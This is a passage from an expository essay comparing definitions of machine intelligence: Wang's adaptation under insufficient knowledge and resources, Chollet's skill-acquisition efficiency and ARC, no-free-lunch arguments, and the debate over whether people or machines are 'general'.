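That system is NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, which Wang designed around his definition. Its designers build in rules of inference, control routines, some basic operations and a grammar for representing beliefs. NARS gets most of its beliefs and skills from experience and can revise any of them, so none is an axiom.

Suppose NARS runs the hospital cart, and kitchen staff need a tray delivered to Ward 4 within ten minutes. The main corridor is closed, and NARS has no routine for that. The request joins other tasks, such as recharging the battery and answering a nurse's question. NARS cannot process them all fully, so it divides its time among them according to priorities that reflect its experience. When it works on the delivery, it picks a related belief from memory and applies an inference rule. It may believe that the service lift goes to the second floor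 and that a bridge runs from there to Ward 4. Together these beliefs give a route that nobody had stored. If a different belief had come up first, NARS might have found a different route, or none in time.

Each belief has a truth-value, which measures how strongly the evidence so far supports it. Wang distinguishes this from a probability because the axioms of probability require consistent beliefs, which a system with too little time cannot guarantee. NARS therefore allows contradictions and reduces them where it can. If the cart finds the bridge locked, the belief that the bridge leads to Ward 4 loses support. When the same request arrives the next day, NARS will have different beliefs and competing tasks, so it may go through different steps and reach a different answer, whereas an ordinary route planner with an unchanged map would repeat the same steps and give the same answer.

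Wang reports that NARS reproduces several human biases, which he regards as inevitable effects of adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. He thinks psychologists have wrongly called some of these biases errors because they judged people by logic and probability theory, which ignore such limits.

Every step NARS takes follows an algorithm, but Wang says that no algorithm covers a whole type of task, because the steps combine differently each time. William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, found this contrast unconvincing. Wang seemed to think that computational AI would need a single algorithm to do everything, and Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, asked who had ever said so. He added that AI researchers have always used heuristics, which he defines as exact algorithms for solving a neighbouring problem whose solution is good enough for the original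 one. An ordinary program can therefore also produce a good enough solution without a perfect procedure.

Rapaport is right that NARS is still a computer program. If we count its whole history as its input, we can even describe it as one fixed procedure. But a heuristic that fails today will fail the same way tomorrow unless something revises it. Wang made this criticism of Simon's programs, which used heuristic search but did not learn better heuristics. The reason the behaviour changes matters, because a program that slows down as its disk fills up also changes its behaviour without learning anything.

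### The case against capability

Wang complains that nobody has a principled list of the problems that require intelligence. His complaint is partly about the "AI effect", people's tendency to withdraw the label "intelligent" once a machine succeeds at a task. Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher at Reykjavik University, thinks Wang's definition explains this effect. In *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, Thórisson (2020) argues that these programs were ordinary software all along. People worked out how to solve the problem and wrote the solution as a program, which could not create new programs itself. In his account, the public credited the software with its programmers' intelligence and later noticed the mistake.

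This is a good explanation of the reaction to Deep Blue. It also predicts that people should be slower to withdraw the label "intelligent" from a machine that worked out a solution for itself. If they withdraw it just as quickly, the effect has more to do with familiarity than with adaptation.

Wang also thinks that lists of problems have held back the field. Different problems usually need different techniques, so researchers who solve them one at a time cannot expect a common theory to emerge. A list of human answers is also a poor standard for a machine whose experience is not human, because the machine's behaviour should depend on its own experience and so differ from a person's. Wang cares whether the machine resembles a person in how experience leads to behaviour.

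Wang argues that exhaustive search does not seem intelligent. A defender of capability can reply that exhaustive search works only where the possibilities are few enough to check. A system that relied on it alone would miss most deadlines, so it would also score poorly on any broad measure of performance with realistic time limits. The method may therefore seem unintelligent to people because it is narrow rather than because it does not adapt.

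The complaint about lists does not apply to every definition by performance. Legg and Hutter include every computable environment, so they do not select problems that require intelligence. Wang himself puts their definition and his own in a separate category, as attempts to find a general principle of rational action. He disagrees with them about AIKR and about what an environment is.

### Why IQ tests mislead about machines

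In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) calls a system's problem-solving ability at time t, S(t), its skill, and identifies its intelligence with S′(t), the rate at which that ability is changing. IQ tests seem to favour the capability view, since they are mostly lists of problems and still predict a good deal about people. Wang replies that these tests measure learning indirectly.

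Two children, for example, both start with an S of 10. By the age of twelve, one has reached 70 and the other 58, so they have gained an average of 5 and 4 points a year. A tester who knows only the scores at twelve can tell who learned faster, because both children started with the same score. A program that its makers loaded with answers scores 95 on its first day and 95 a year later. It has the highest score of the three but a learning rate of zero. The tester can't estimate that rate from the later score without also knowing the program's starting score.

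Wang finds support in the original formula for IQ, which divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age. An eight-year-old who performed like a typical ten-year-old had a quotient of 1.25. The quotient resembles a rate of learning, but it is an average over the child's whole life, while S′(t) is the rate at a given moment. A child who learned quickly until the age of five and then slowed down would keep a high quotient for years.

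His explanation also depends on Colvin's premise of a common opportunity to learn, because children who start at the same level may still differ at twelve if one went to a better school. A person and a program share neither a starting point nor an opportunity to learn, and the same is true of two programs from different companies.

According to Wang, an ordinary program's skill stays constant, while a conventional machine-learning system's skill improves during training and then levels off. A system like NARS never stops learning, and it learns at a roughly constant rate because that rate depends on its built-in machinery. Better training would make NARS more skilled but no more intelligent. To make it more intelligent, its designers would have to give it a more expressive grammar, more inference rules or more senses, or improve its use of time and memory.

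The rate cannot be literally constant, because a finite memory cannot hold an ever-growing stock of skills. Measuring S′ is also in some tension with defining adaptation as an attempt. After Cart B learned to use the east lift at noon, the hospital moved the lunch hour, and the cart's score fell because of what it had learned. Inferring adaptivity from a change in scores therefore requires an environment stable enough for what the agent learned to still apply.

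Wang does not think a single test could settle how intelligent a system is. A test has to use particular problems, and any choice of them introduces some bias, so each test provides only some evidence. He prefers comparisons to absolute scores. If a system is more intelligent than 70% of the systems compared with it, its "IQ" is 70 until the comparison group changes.

### The survey and the commentaries

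Wang's definition is popular, at least in its short form. Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis asked experts, including researchers and AI engineers, about nine definitions of intelligence. Chen reports in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that Wang's had the most support, with 56% of respondents agreeing or strongly agreeing with it.

A survey like this can show which wordings people in a field find acceptable. That is evidence about a dictionary definition, but Wang offered a working definition, whose value depends on the research it leads to. The same person can also agree with both kinds of definition, so a majority for adaptation is not a majority against capability. Some respondents may have taken "adapt" to mean adapting successfully, which is not what Wang means.

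The AI researcher Peter Stone made a related criticism in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (2020). He objected that Wang's definition does not stand alone, because readers need another two and a half pages to find out what "adapt" and "insufficient" mean. He concluded that it falls short on exactness, one of the requirements Wang had taken from Carnap. This seems a little harsh, because Legg and Hutter's one-line definition also needs a long explanation. But their explanation ends in a formula that ranks any two agents, while Wang's leaves some pairs of systems unranked.

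Stone mainly worried that a narrow definition would exclude useful work from the field. He called Wang's definition "a" definition of AI but not "the" definition, and preferred a "big tent" in which many definitions coexist. Wang had already granted that no working definition is the correct one. They disagree about whether projects with different definitions belong to one field or to several that share a name for historical reasons. Resolving this disagreement would not establish whether adaptivity is a better criterion than capability.

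Monett, Lewis and colleagues (2020) published Stone's commentary, along with Rapaport's and Thórisson's, in *Special Issue "On Defining Artificial Intelligence"*. Legg, Chollet, Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin also contributed. In their reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin asked for task success to play a slightly larger role. Wang has since written that Chollet's definition overlaps with his own, but he considers Chollet's visual puzzle test, ARC, too dependent on vision to suit NARS.

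In *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, Sutton defends McCarthy's definition, under which whether a thermostat has a goal depends partly on the observer. Wang holds that a thermostat has no intelligence, whoever is observing it, because experience does not change how it responds. His criterion depends less on the observer in this case, although one still has to identify a system's goals to tell adaptation from mere change.

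Rapaport passed on a puzzle from his colleague Daniel Schlegel. If intelligence is adaptation, an action would seem to stop being intelligent once the agent understands the task so well that it no longer needs to adapt. The AI effect would then reappear within Wang's definition. Schlegel answered that Wang defines intelligence as a capacity. A doctor who recognizes measles at a glance is still intelligent because the doctor has the capacity to adapt, even when not using it. Thórisson read the definition the same way. He wrote that people do many things by routine but would hardly count as intelligent if they did nothing else.

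This solves the puzzle for agents but not for actions. Most people would call the quick diagnosis intelligent, but Wang can call it only skilled, or a product of earlier intelligence. He could defend this departure from ordinary usage as Carnap defended the zoologists' narrower concept of fish, but he would have to show that separating the two words leads to better research.

Thórisson called Wang's definition the most important so far, largely because it focuses on novelty. Even an hour's walk through a city involves too many interactions for anyone to work out every response beforehand and store it in a table. But he thought "adaptation" was too vague, since people also say that sand adapts to the shape of a bucket. His amendment, "discretionarily constrained adaptation", requires that the agent or someone else can place arbitrary constraints on how the agent adapts. For example, one can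 ask a person to do the dishes without breaking any or to finish them before noon, whereas nobody can give evolution such instructions.

The amendment excludes sand and evolution, but it also brings the definition closer to capability. An agent that accepted every constraint but broke all the dishes would have shown little capacity to handle constraints. Thórisson's version therefore seems to require some success at keeping to the constraints, while Wang's required only an attempt supported by past experience.

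### A standard for machines

In January 2026, Chen raised the problem that "adaptation" may mean different things for animals and for machines. An animal adapts successfully if it changes its behaviour in a way that improves its chances of surviving or reproducing. A machine has no such interest, so its adaptation needs another standard. Chen suggested judging it by whether the range of tasks the machine can do grows. By this standard, if a person and an AI system learn to recognize faces in Japan and can then recognize faces in the United States, the Netherlands and Kenya, both have adapted.

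This standard is easy to apply, but it does not measure what Wang means by adaptation. A system that recognizes Kenyan faces at first sight may not have changed since its training ended. Generalizing from Japanese faces is an achievement, but a tester would see adaptation only if the system did poorly at first and improved with experience. Chen also objects that definitions based on adaptation emphasize reactions to the present and neglect planning. This objection does not apply to Wang's definition, in which adapting includes using experience to predict the future.

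Wang's test is whether a system would reach its goals if the future resembled its past. It applies to a fox looking for food as well as to a cart delivering trays, so Wang does not need survival as a standard for animals either. Chen mentions bird migration as an adaptation that is partly instinct. The inherited part does not count, because that change took place over generations. But the test works only if someone can say what the system's goals are. An engineer can look up the cart's goals in its specification, while a tester has to infer the fox's goals from its behaviour or assume that it is trying to survive.

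## Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

In 2019, François Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. By his definition, a system is more intelligent the less built-in knowledge and experience it needs to become skilled at tasks that nothing had prepared it for.

### How to buy a skill

Chollet rejects skill alone as a measure of intelligence because experimenters can raise a system's skill as much as they like, either by building in knowledge before it meets a task, as the engineers did when they stored a map in Cart A, or by supplying more training data. A program that has stored a good move for nearly every situation in a game can play well by looking up the closest match, even if it would be helpless in a situation unlike any it has stored. A person who works out good moves after an afternoon's play may get the same score, and a tester who saw only the scores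 could not tell which player would cope better with a change of rules.

The blog post *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* discusses OpenAI Five, a program that beat human players at the video game Dota 2 after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years. By the post's estimate, professional players need fewer than ten years of practice. A few days after Five's first wins, people had practised enough to beat it.

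Chollet tried to prevent models from solving his ARC puzzles through practice alone by giving each puzzle its own rule and keeping the official test set secret. But *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, describes how developers can still train models for these puzzles. They ask a model to invent similar puzzles and solve them, check the solutions automatically, train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this for millions of puzzles. The model has then practised on puzzles close to almost any in the test, so it needs to adapt little. The foundation believes this happened with the first two versions of its test, whether by accident or on purpose.

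People can also make a model more skilled at a task by supplying the strategy. The foundation hired researchers to write "harnesses", software that surrounds a model with extra instructions and tools, for a few of its newer test games. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. The model itself did not change, so most of the credit for the improvement belongs to the people who wrote the harness.

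### The program that plays and the system behind it

Chollet assigns credit by separating the skill program, which acts in a task, from the intelligent system, which produces that program. During training, the skill program attempts the task and the system revises it in response to feedback. During evaluation, the program runs on its own. A trained chess network is a skill program, and the system behind it is a learning algorithm with its initial settings. Deep Blue was also a skill program, but the system behind it consisted largely of IBM's engineers. In Chollet's terms, Deep Blue's victory was evidence of the engineers' intelligence, and Thórisson saw it the same way.

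A language model is a product of training, but it may also work out a method for solving an unfamiliar puzzle from a few solved examples that a user provides. Everything the model learned in pretraining counts as priors if a tester treats the finished model as the system, and as experience if the tester treats the learning algorithm as the system. In Chollet's formula, both priors and experience lower a system's intelligence score.

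### The formula

With some subscripts left out, the formula is

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \in \text{scope}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

The scope is the set of tasks on which the tester wants to compare systems, and T is one of them. The threshold θ_T is the level of skill the system must reach in T. The tester also sets ω_T, the value of reaching that level, which puts scores from different tasks on a common scale. C is a curriculum, the series of situations and feedback from which the system learns. Some curricula are more effective than others, so the formula includes every curriculum that brings the system to the threshold and weights each by its probability, p_C.

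The other terms are generalization difficulty (GD), priors (P) and experience (E). They measure information by the length of the shortest program that produces something, which is the Kolmogorov complexity that Legg and Hutter used. Chollet writes it as H. Let S be the shortest program that reaches the threshold in the evaluation, S_train the shortest program that does as well as possible in training, and A₀ the system before training. Then

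$$GD = \frac{H(S \mid S_{\text{train}}, A_0)}{H(S)} \qquad\qquad P = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid A_0)}{H(S)}$$

where H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces S with the help of X.

Suppose writing S takes 1,000 bits. If someone who had both the best training solution and the untrained system would still need 300 bits to write S, the generalization difficulty is 0.3. If the evaluation only repeats the training, the difficulty is close to 0, and so is the task's contribution to the score. If having the untrained system alone reduces the bits needed from 1,000 to 900, the system's priors are 0.1.

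Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, again as a fraction of H(S). Each step adds the number of bits by which the new data would reduce the information still needed for a solution, given the system's current state. Irrelevant data add nothing, nor do data that repeat what the system has already learned. But if the system fails to learn a useful fact, the formula counts that fact again each time it appears, so slow learners end up with large totals for experience.

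### A simplified example

Suppose two robot carts learn to deliver trays in a new hospital. Both reach a skill of 0.9, the task has a value of 1, and its generalization difficulty is 0.5 for both. For simplicity, priors and experience are in made-up units instead of Chollet's fractions. The first cart starts with 20 units of priors and needs 80 of experience, a total of 100. The second starts with 2,000 and needs 8,000, a total of 10,000. The first scores 0.9 × 0.5 / 100, or 0.0045, and the second scores 0.000045, a hundredth as much.

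The denominator depends only on the sum of priors and experience, so 80 units of priors and 20 of experience would also total 100. Extra skill would not help the cart with the larger denominator much. Even with perfect skill, it would be only one-ninetieth as efficient as the other cart.

The threshold keeps a system from scoring higher because it stopped learning early. Without it, a cart that stopped at a skill of 0.45 after 10 units would score 0.0225, five times as much as the cart that went on to 0.9. Chollet therefore compares systems at the same level of skill, although he also gives a version that uses the best level each system can reach.

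Two programs that each solved about 20% of ARC puzzles come close to a real example, though they were tested on different sets of puzzles. The winner of a 2020 competition searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes CompressARC, a network of only 76,000 parameters that starts from random settings and learns each puzzle from that puzzle alone. CompressARC should rank well ahead by Chollet's criterion, but to say how far ahead, someone would have to quantify both the hand-written operations and the human ingenuity in CompressARC's design.

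### Between Wang and Legg and Hutter

Unlike Wang, Chollet requires success. Wang counts Cart B's switch to the east lift as adaptation even though it later made deliveries worse. In Chollet's formula, training that leaves a system below the threshold contributes nothing. But Wang requires a system to work in real time with limited resources, while Chollet's formula has no term for time or computing power.

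Legg and Hutter were willing to call an impossibly large table of stored answers intelligent. Chollet's formula gives it a score of zero, because the table contains the whole solution from the start and leaves nothing to generalize. Legg and Hutter's measure rewards fast learning but deducts nothing for an agent's initial knowledge.

*Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* questions whether Chollet's measure is a new kind of measure. One can treat "here are some labelled pictures, now label the next one" as a single, more general task and measure skill at that. The same redescription turned Cart B's adaptivity into capability at a broader job. It describes the numerator but leaves out the denominator, since two systems could be equally good at the broader task even if only one of them had practised on a million tasks of the same form.

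### Less intelligent or better prepared?

Dividing by priors is supposed to correct for head starts, such as a bookkeeper's advantage over a child in learning a new tax rule, but prior knowledge lowers the score twice, by enlarging the denominator and by shrinking the generalization difficulty in the numerator. Suppose the rule takes 1,000 bits and the bookkeeper's knowledge already supplies 950. The bookkeeper's priors are 0.95, and the generalization difficulty cannot exceed 0.05, since only 50 bits are left to find. A child whose knowledge supplies 100 bits has priors of 0.1 and a difficulty of up to 0.9.

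The score is better interpreted as a measure of how much a success reveals about the ability to learn, and a bookkeeper's success with a tax rule reveals little. It would be strange to conclude that studying tax law makes people less intelligent. A fair comparison would use a task on which neither person has a head start, such as an unfamiliar card game.

A head start from earlier training can be very large even when the learning algorithm stays the same. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained small models on chess games but withheld the training signal for getting out of check. The models read players' replies to check, but training never corrected their predictions of those moves. When they later switched the corrections on, the best-trained models reached the target level with less than 1% of the data that a blank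 model of the same size needed. The figure rises to between 3.1% and 7.5% with a short preparatory stretch of training without the corrections included.

The control was a scrambled version of the rule, with the labels of the moves swapped around. Blank models needed almost the same amount of data for both versions, but the trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much for the scrambled one. Much of the saving therefore came from what the models had learned about chess, not from a general improvement in learning. If speed of learning were the only measure of intelligence, the chess training would have made the same algorithm many times more intelligent.

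Chollet's formula penalizes priors only if they contain information about the particular solution. A good general method of learning, such as changing one thing at a time and seeing what happens, is barely penalized, because it takes few bits to describe and does little to shorten the description of any particular solution. Training that improves such methods therefore makes a system more intelligent by Chollet's measure, while training that stores parts of the solutions only makes it better prepared.

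### Priors in a trained network

This distinction is hard to apply to a trained network, because nobody can list what it knows. When Chollet and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC puzzles, which represent colours as numbers, the model's reasoning correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colours. They concluded that the model had absorbed a good deal of ARC data and that this helped it, but they could not quantify how much. If even Chollet's team cannot quantify a system's priors for his own test, nobody can calculate a score with the formula.

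A full list of the training data would not solve the problem. The chess models that never received corrections for their replies to check still learned much of the skill from the rest of the game. When a player in check had at least two legal replies, a model ranked the move actually played highest among them in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% expected by chance. So a developer can truthfully say that a model was never trained on a skill even though the model has substantial priors for it.

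Marosi and Antal's method suggests a substitute for P, which is to compare how much data a trained model and a blank one need to learn the same skill. But the tester has to keep the skill out of the original training and then train a blank copy. That is practical for small chess models, but very expensive for the largest language models and impossible for outsiders who can reach a model only through its maker's website.

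### Human priors as the standard

In practice, Chollet holds priors constant instead of measuring them. ARC presupposes only "core knowledge", which people have at birth or acquire soon after. It includes simple geometry, a sense of number, and the ideas that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals. If two test-takers have this knowledge and no other knowledge that helps, neither starts with an advantage.

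*On the universal definition of intelligence* criticizes this standard as human-centred. Chollet accepts the description. He considers human intelligence highly specialized and wants to measure machines against it rather than a universal ideal. An analogy in *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* helps his case. If physical fitness meant performance at an average location in the solar system, every human would have zero fitness. A usable measure must assume some range of conditions, and for many purposes the human range is a sensible choice.

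The choice still affects the ranking. The same post notes that people solve problems in two and three dimensions by instinct but fail at the simplest ones in four. A machine that handled four dimensions as easily as two would get no credit for it in a test built on human priors. Such a test measures how efficiently a system learns the kinds of things people learn easily, which is less than Legg and Hutter hoped to capture. The test also cannot fully hold priors constant, because even when the puzzles require only core knowledge, its designers cannot remove the extra knowledge that makes them easier for a network.

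### Quantities that nobody can compute

The computer scientist Yuri Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, likes the idea of skill-acquisition efficiency but finds the mathematics unconvincing. Chollet treats the choice of programming language as unimportant because it changes the length of a program by at most a constant. Gurevich shows that such a constant can greatly change a ratio of program lengths. Suppose the numerator of the generalization difficulty is 1 bit and the denominator is 100 bits, which makes the difficulty 0.01. In a language that makes every program a million bits longer, the same task has a difficulty of almost 1. Even 100 extra bits would raise the difficulty to about 0.5.

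Gurevich grants that it would work in principle for testers to agree in advance on a language with very little built in. But they still could not compute H, and no computable estimate stays within a fixed distance of it in every case. He concludes that the theory is an inspiration for Chollet's work rather than its foundation.

Legg and Hutter's measure is also uncomputable, and Chollet could reply, as they do, that a definition is not a test. Their formula is easier to approximate, however, because Legg and Veness could sample random programs without calculating any complexities. For Chollet's formula, the tester has to find the lengths for each task and system, and random sampling does not reveal them. A score on ARC is therefore a percentage of puzzles solved, not an estimate of I, and its value as evidence depends on how well the designers controlled the other terms.

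### Data, computing power and time

How efficiently a system learns depends on which resource is measured. *On the universal definition of intelligence* objects that defining intelligence by learning efficiency would rank AI systems far above people, because they can memorize hundreds of thousands of data points in a short time. That ranking is based on time. Measured by the amount of experience, OpenAI Five was thousands of times less efficient than a professional player.

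CompressARC, by contrast, uses no data except the puzzle it is solving, but it works on each puzzle for about 20 minutes, while a person typically needs about 30 seconds. Systems that see the same examples can differ just as widely in the computing power they use, and the 2019 formula does not account for this difference. Chollet and colleagues report that on one ARC puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro produced 96 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning and Gemini 3 Deep Think produced 138,000.

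The ARC Prize Foundation later combined data, time, computing power and risk into a single count of the actions a system takes, a choice that *ARC-AGI-3* calls an "opinionated decision". Reasoning between actions does not count, so a model that thinks for an hour before each move can get the same score as one that moves immediately, as it could in Legg and Hutter's framework.

The ranking can also depend on the threshold. Suppose student A reaches 90% after 10 lessons and 99% after 60, while student B reaches 90% after 20 lessons and 99% after 30. A is twice as efficient at the 90% threshold, but B is twice as efficient at 99%. Chen raises this problem of crossing learning curves, but is wrong to infer that the definition presupposes a constant rate of learning. The formula counts the total experience up to the threshold, even if the rate varies along the way. The tester still has to choose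 the threshold, much as a tester of Legg and Hutter's agents has to choose the length of a trial. Chen also says that Chollet assumes unlimited data, but this reverses Chollet's argument that skill means little when data are unlimited.

Efficiency can still be a useful criterion. Buyers compare cars by fuel consumption and by price without expecting the two rankings to agree. But a claim that one agent is "more efficient at acquiring skills" than another is incomplete unless it specifies the resource and the level of skill.

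### One class of puzzle

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares five families of definitions of AGI and gives Chollet's a high mark for being easy to turn into a test. That mark is for the ARC puzzles, which anyone can administer. Gurevich's complaint is about the formula, so the two judgments don't conflict.

Aguilera Briones warns that the benchmark may measure aptitude at one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. Defenders answer that the puzzles are diverse and easy for people, so a system that fails them must lack something important. That is a good reason to take failures seriously, but the argument is weaker for successes. A system that solves the puzzles may have a general ability to learn, or its makers may have trained it on millions of practice puzzles.

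Gurevich doubts that everything people mean by "intelligence" reduces to efficient learning, though he finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a manifestation of it. When he asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about the definition, Valiant asked which real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. Chollet's best answer is probably Cattell's fluid intelligence. If so, systems that learn ARC puzzles efficiently should also be quick to learn tasks that don't involve coloured grids.

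## Which tasks count, and who does the adapting

The AI researcher Yann LeCun, paraphrasing the psychologist Jean Piaget, describes intelligence as "what you do when you don't know". According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he used the saying in 2026 to argue that current language models are not intelligent. The saying is incomplete as a criterion because it does not specify which unfamiliar tasks an agent must handle, and no agent can handle all of them. It also leaves open whether "you" includes the developers who retrain a program when it gets stuck.

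### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorem limits what any learner can do. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose two learners have tried the same six kinds, found none of them tasty, and now have to predict whether the other two are. One expects the pattern to continue and predicts that neither is tasty, while the other, a contrarian, predicts that both are.

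| The truth about the two untried kinds | Right answers from "neither" | Right answers from "both" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither is tasty | 2 | 0 |
| Only the first is tasty | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second is tasty | 1 | 1 |
| Both are tasty | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Both learners average one right answer out of two, the same as a coin toss. This holds whatever the learner has already tried, because every combination of answers for the untried kinds remains possible. In general, if all possible labellings count equally, every learner has the same average accuracy on cases it has not seen.

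The theorem does not imply that all learners are equally good in practice. If the four possibilities in the table are still equally likely after six bad bowls, the learner has learned nothing from tasting them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore object that counting all labellings equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. David Wolpert, who published the first of these theorems, does not recommend that assumption either. But in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he adds that rejecting it is not enough to justify a particular learner, because one also needs a reason to think that the learner suits the problems it will meet.

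For search problems, where the aim is to find the best of many options, mathematicians know exactly when the theorem holds. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all methods do equally well on average only if every problem in the set is equally likely and shuffling the scores among the options always produces another problem in the set. They think the kinds of problems people face in practice are unlikely to meet this condition.

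A weaker claim still holds without any assumption about which situations are likely. In standard settings, every learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. So no agent can adapt to everything, but one agent might still adapt well to everything it is likely to meet.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, found evidence that real problems have enough in common for this. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks, arranged the numbers like pixels, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still learned to predict the outcomes, and the researchers proved guarantees that accounted for most of the networks' accuracy on new cases.

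An adaptive agent cannot learn from experience alone which assumptions to make. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that the same counting argument applies to learning how to learn. Its example is an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule that answers every number from 0 to 18 with a number in that range. Each day brings one number, and only the creatures that answer with the same number survive. After 4, 8 and 11, every survivor has given three right answers. But if all possible rules were equally common at the start, only one survivor in 19 will answer a new number correctly, which is no better than chance. The survivors do better only if simple rules such as "repeat the number" were more common to begin with.

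So selection cannot create the first useful bias. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend a bias towards rules that take few bits to specify, given all the information the learner already has. Simplicity then depends on what information the learner has, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that was the same for every agent.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that no notion of "general learning" is independent of a distribution of tasks. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts the same limit but does not treat it as a threat to the concept of intelligence, which it restricts to problems in worlds with regularities. This restriction answers the challenge from that theorem, but it is far too loose for a tester to decide which regularities to include.

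### Are people general?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), LeCun, Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv sort definitions of AGI by whether a system has to learn tasks or do them "out of the box", and by which tasks count. The tasks can be anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or only the important things people can do.

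They consider "anything at all" infeasible, citing the no free lunch theorem and arguing that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each task if it divided that energy among infinitely many. The second argument assumes that each task needs its own share, but a person who learns to read becomes better prepared for thousands of tasks at once. The four researchers acknowledge that related tasks can help each other in training, but emphasize that tasks can also interfere.

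They also deny that people are general. Evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, such as walking and recognizing objects, and left them poor at much else. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever. He is good only by human standards, since programs that are not particularly hard to write play far better. Some animals can also navigate by echoes better than people can.

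They propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" as a better goal. Such a system could adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people cannot. They expect specialized systems to outperform general ones, and would not want the same AI to fold both proteins and laundry. However, their definition still requires a system that could learn to do either, so it requires less breadth in the skills a system ends up with but a great deal in what it can learn.

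LeCun had already argued about this in public with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialize to some degree in what it is learning. But he called brains general in the sense of a Turing machine, an idealized computer that can carry out any computation. He said that with enough time, memory and data, a brain could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that even if this is true, people have finite time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They argue that people feel general because they cannot see their own blind spots.

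The Turing-machine sense of "general" is too broad. A home computer from the 1980s would qualify if it had unlimited memory, because it could run any program. But without a suitable program it would learn nothing from experience, so it couldn't find the right program for a task by itself.

Counting all possible problems is too strict, however. There are 2^1,048,576 rules that give a yes-or-no answer based on 20 yes-or-no facts, and nearly all are patternless lists of about a million answers. No learner could reliably learn such a list from a few examples, so failing to do so is hardly a blind spot.

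Chess is a better test case because its rules are simple and people care about it. It supports both sides. Evolution did not prepare people for chess, yet they learn it, which suggests that humans can learn a wide range of things. But they play at a low level compared with machines. Hassabis and LeCun could agree on both points and still disagree about whether "general" should refer to the range or the level.

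### Speed also needs a list of tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues would measure how fast a system adapts instead of testing it on a list of benchmarks, but someone still has to choose which tasks the system will learn.

Suppose robot X learns a new card game in 1 hour and a new way to fold laundry in 50 hours, while robot Y needs 10 hours for either. On a test with one task of each kind, X averages 25.5 hours and Y averages 10, so Y is faster. On a test with nine card games and one folding task, X averages 5.9 hours and is faster than Y. Goldfeder and colleagues limit their definition to tasks with "utility" but don't define the word. They think its exact meaning matters little to their argument, but it can change which robot ranks higher.

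A tester might reasonably hope that speed on a few tasks will predict speed on many others, but a tester of performance can also hope that performance on a sample of tasks will predict performance on others. Barack and Jaegle (2022) observe in *Extended Intelligence* that even a very varied set of tests defines one specific task, which is to do well on that set.

### An agent in its surroundings

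Barack and Jaegle argue that no agent is intelligent by itself. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully and attribute it to an agent together with its context, which can include tools, other people and the physical environment.

In one example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and is looking for a museum in Manhattan. He takes wrong turns, but the street grid limits how lost he can get, and he eventually arrives. Notto has the same illness but gets there sooner because he keeps directions in a notebook. Wotto, who is also ill, loses his phone on a hike and wanders at random because he cannot use anything in the woods to find his way.

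These cases show that success depends on the context, but not that the context is part of what is intelligent. Barack and Jaegle raise this objection. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but carbon dioxide is not part of the plant. They answer that something outside the agent belongs to the intelligent system if the agent needs it for this type of task but not for all types. Otto needs oxygen for everything he does, so oxygen is not part of the system, but Notto's notebook is. They admit that this rule will not settle every case. The same reasoning would also imply, oddly, that the tea in which sugar dissolves is part of what is soluble, but people attribute solubility to the sugar. Intelligence could similarly be relative to a context and still belong to the agent.

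Barack and Jaegle mention in passing that a hiker without Wotto's illness could learn to find the way from bent twigs or the angle of the sun. Both hikers are in the same woods, so the difference must lie in the hikers, specifically in their adaptivity. But adapting also depends on what the environment offers. Cart B got around the partition only because the hospital had other corridors.

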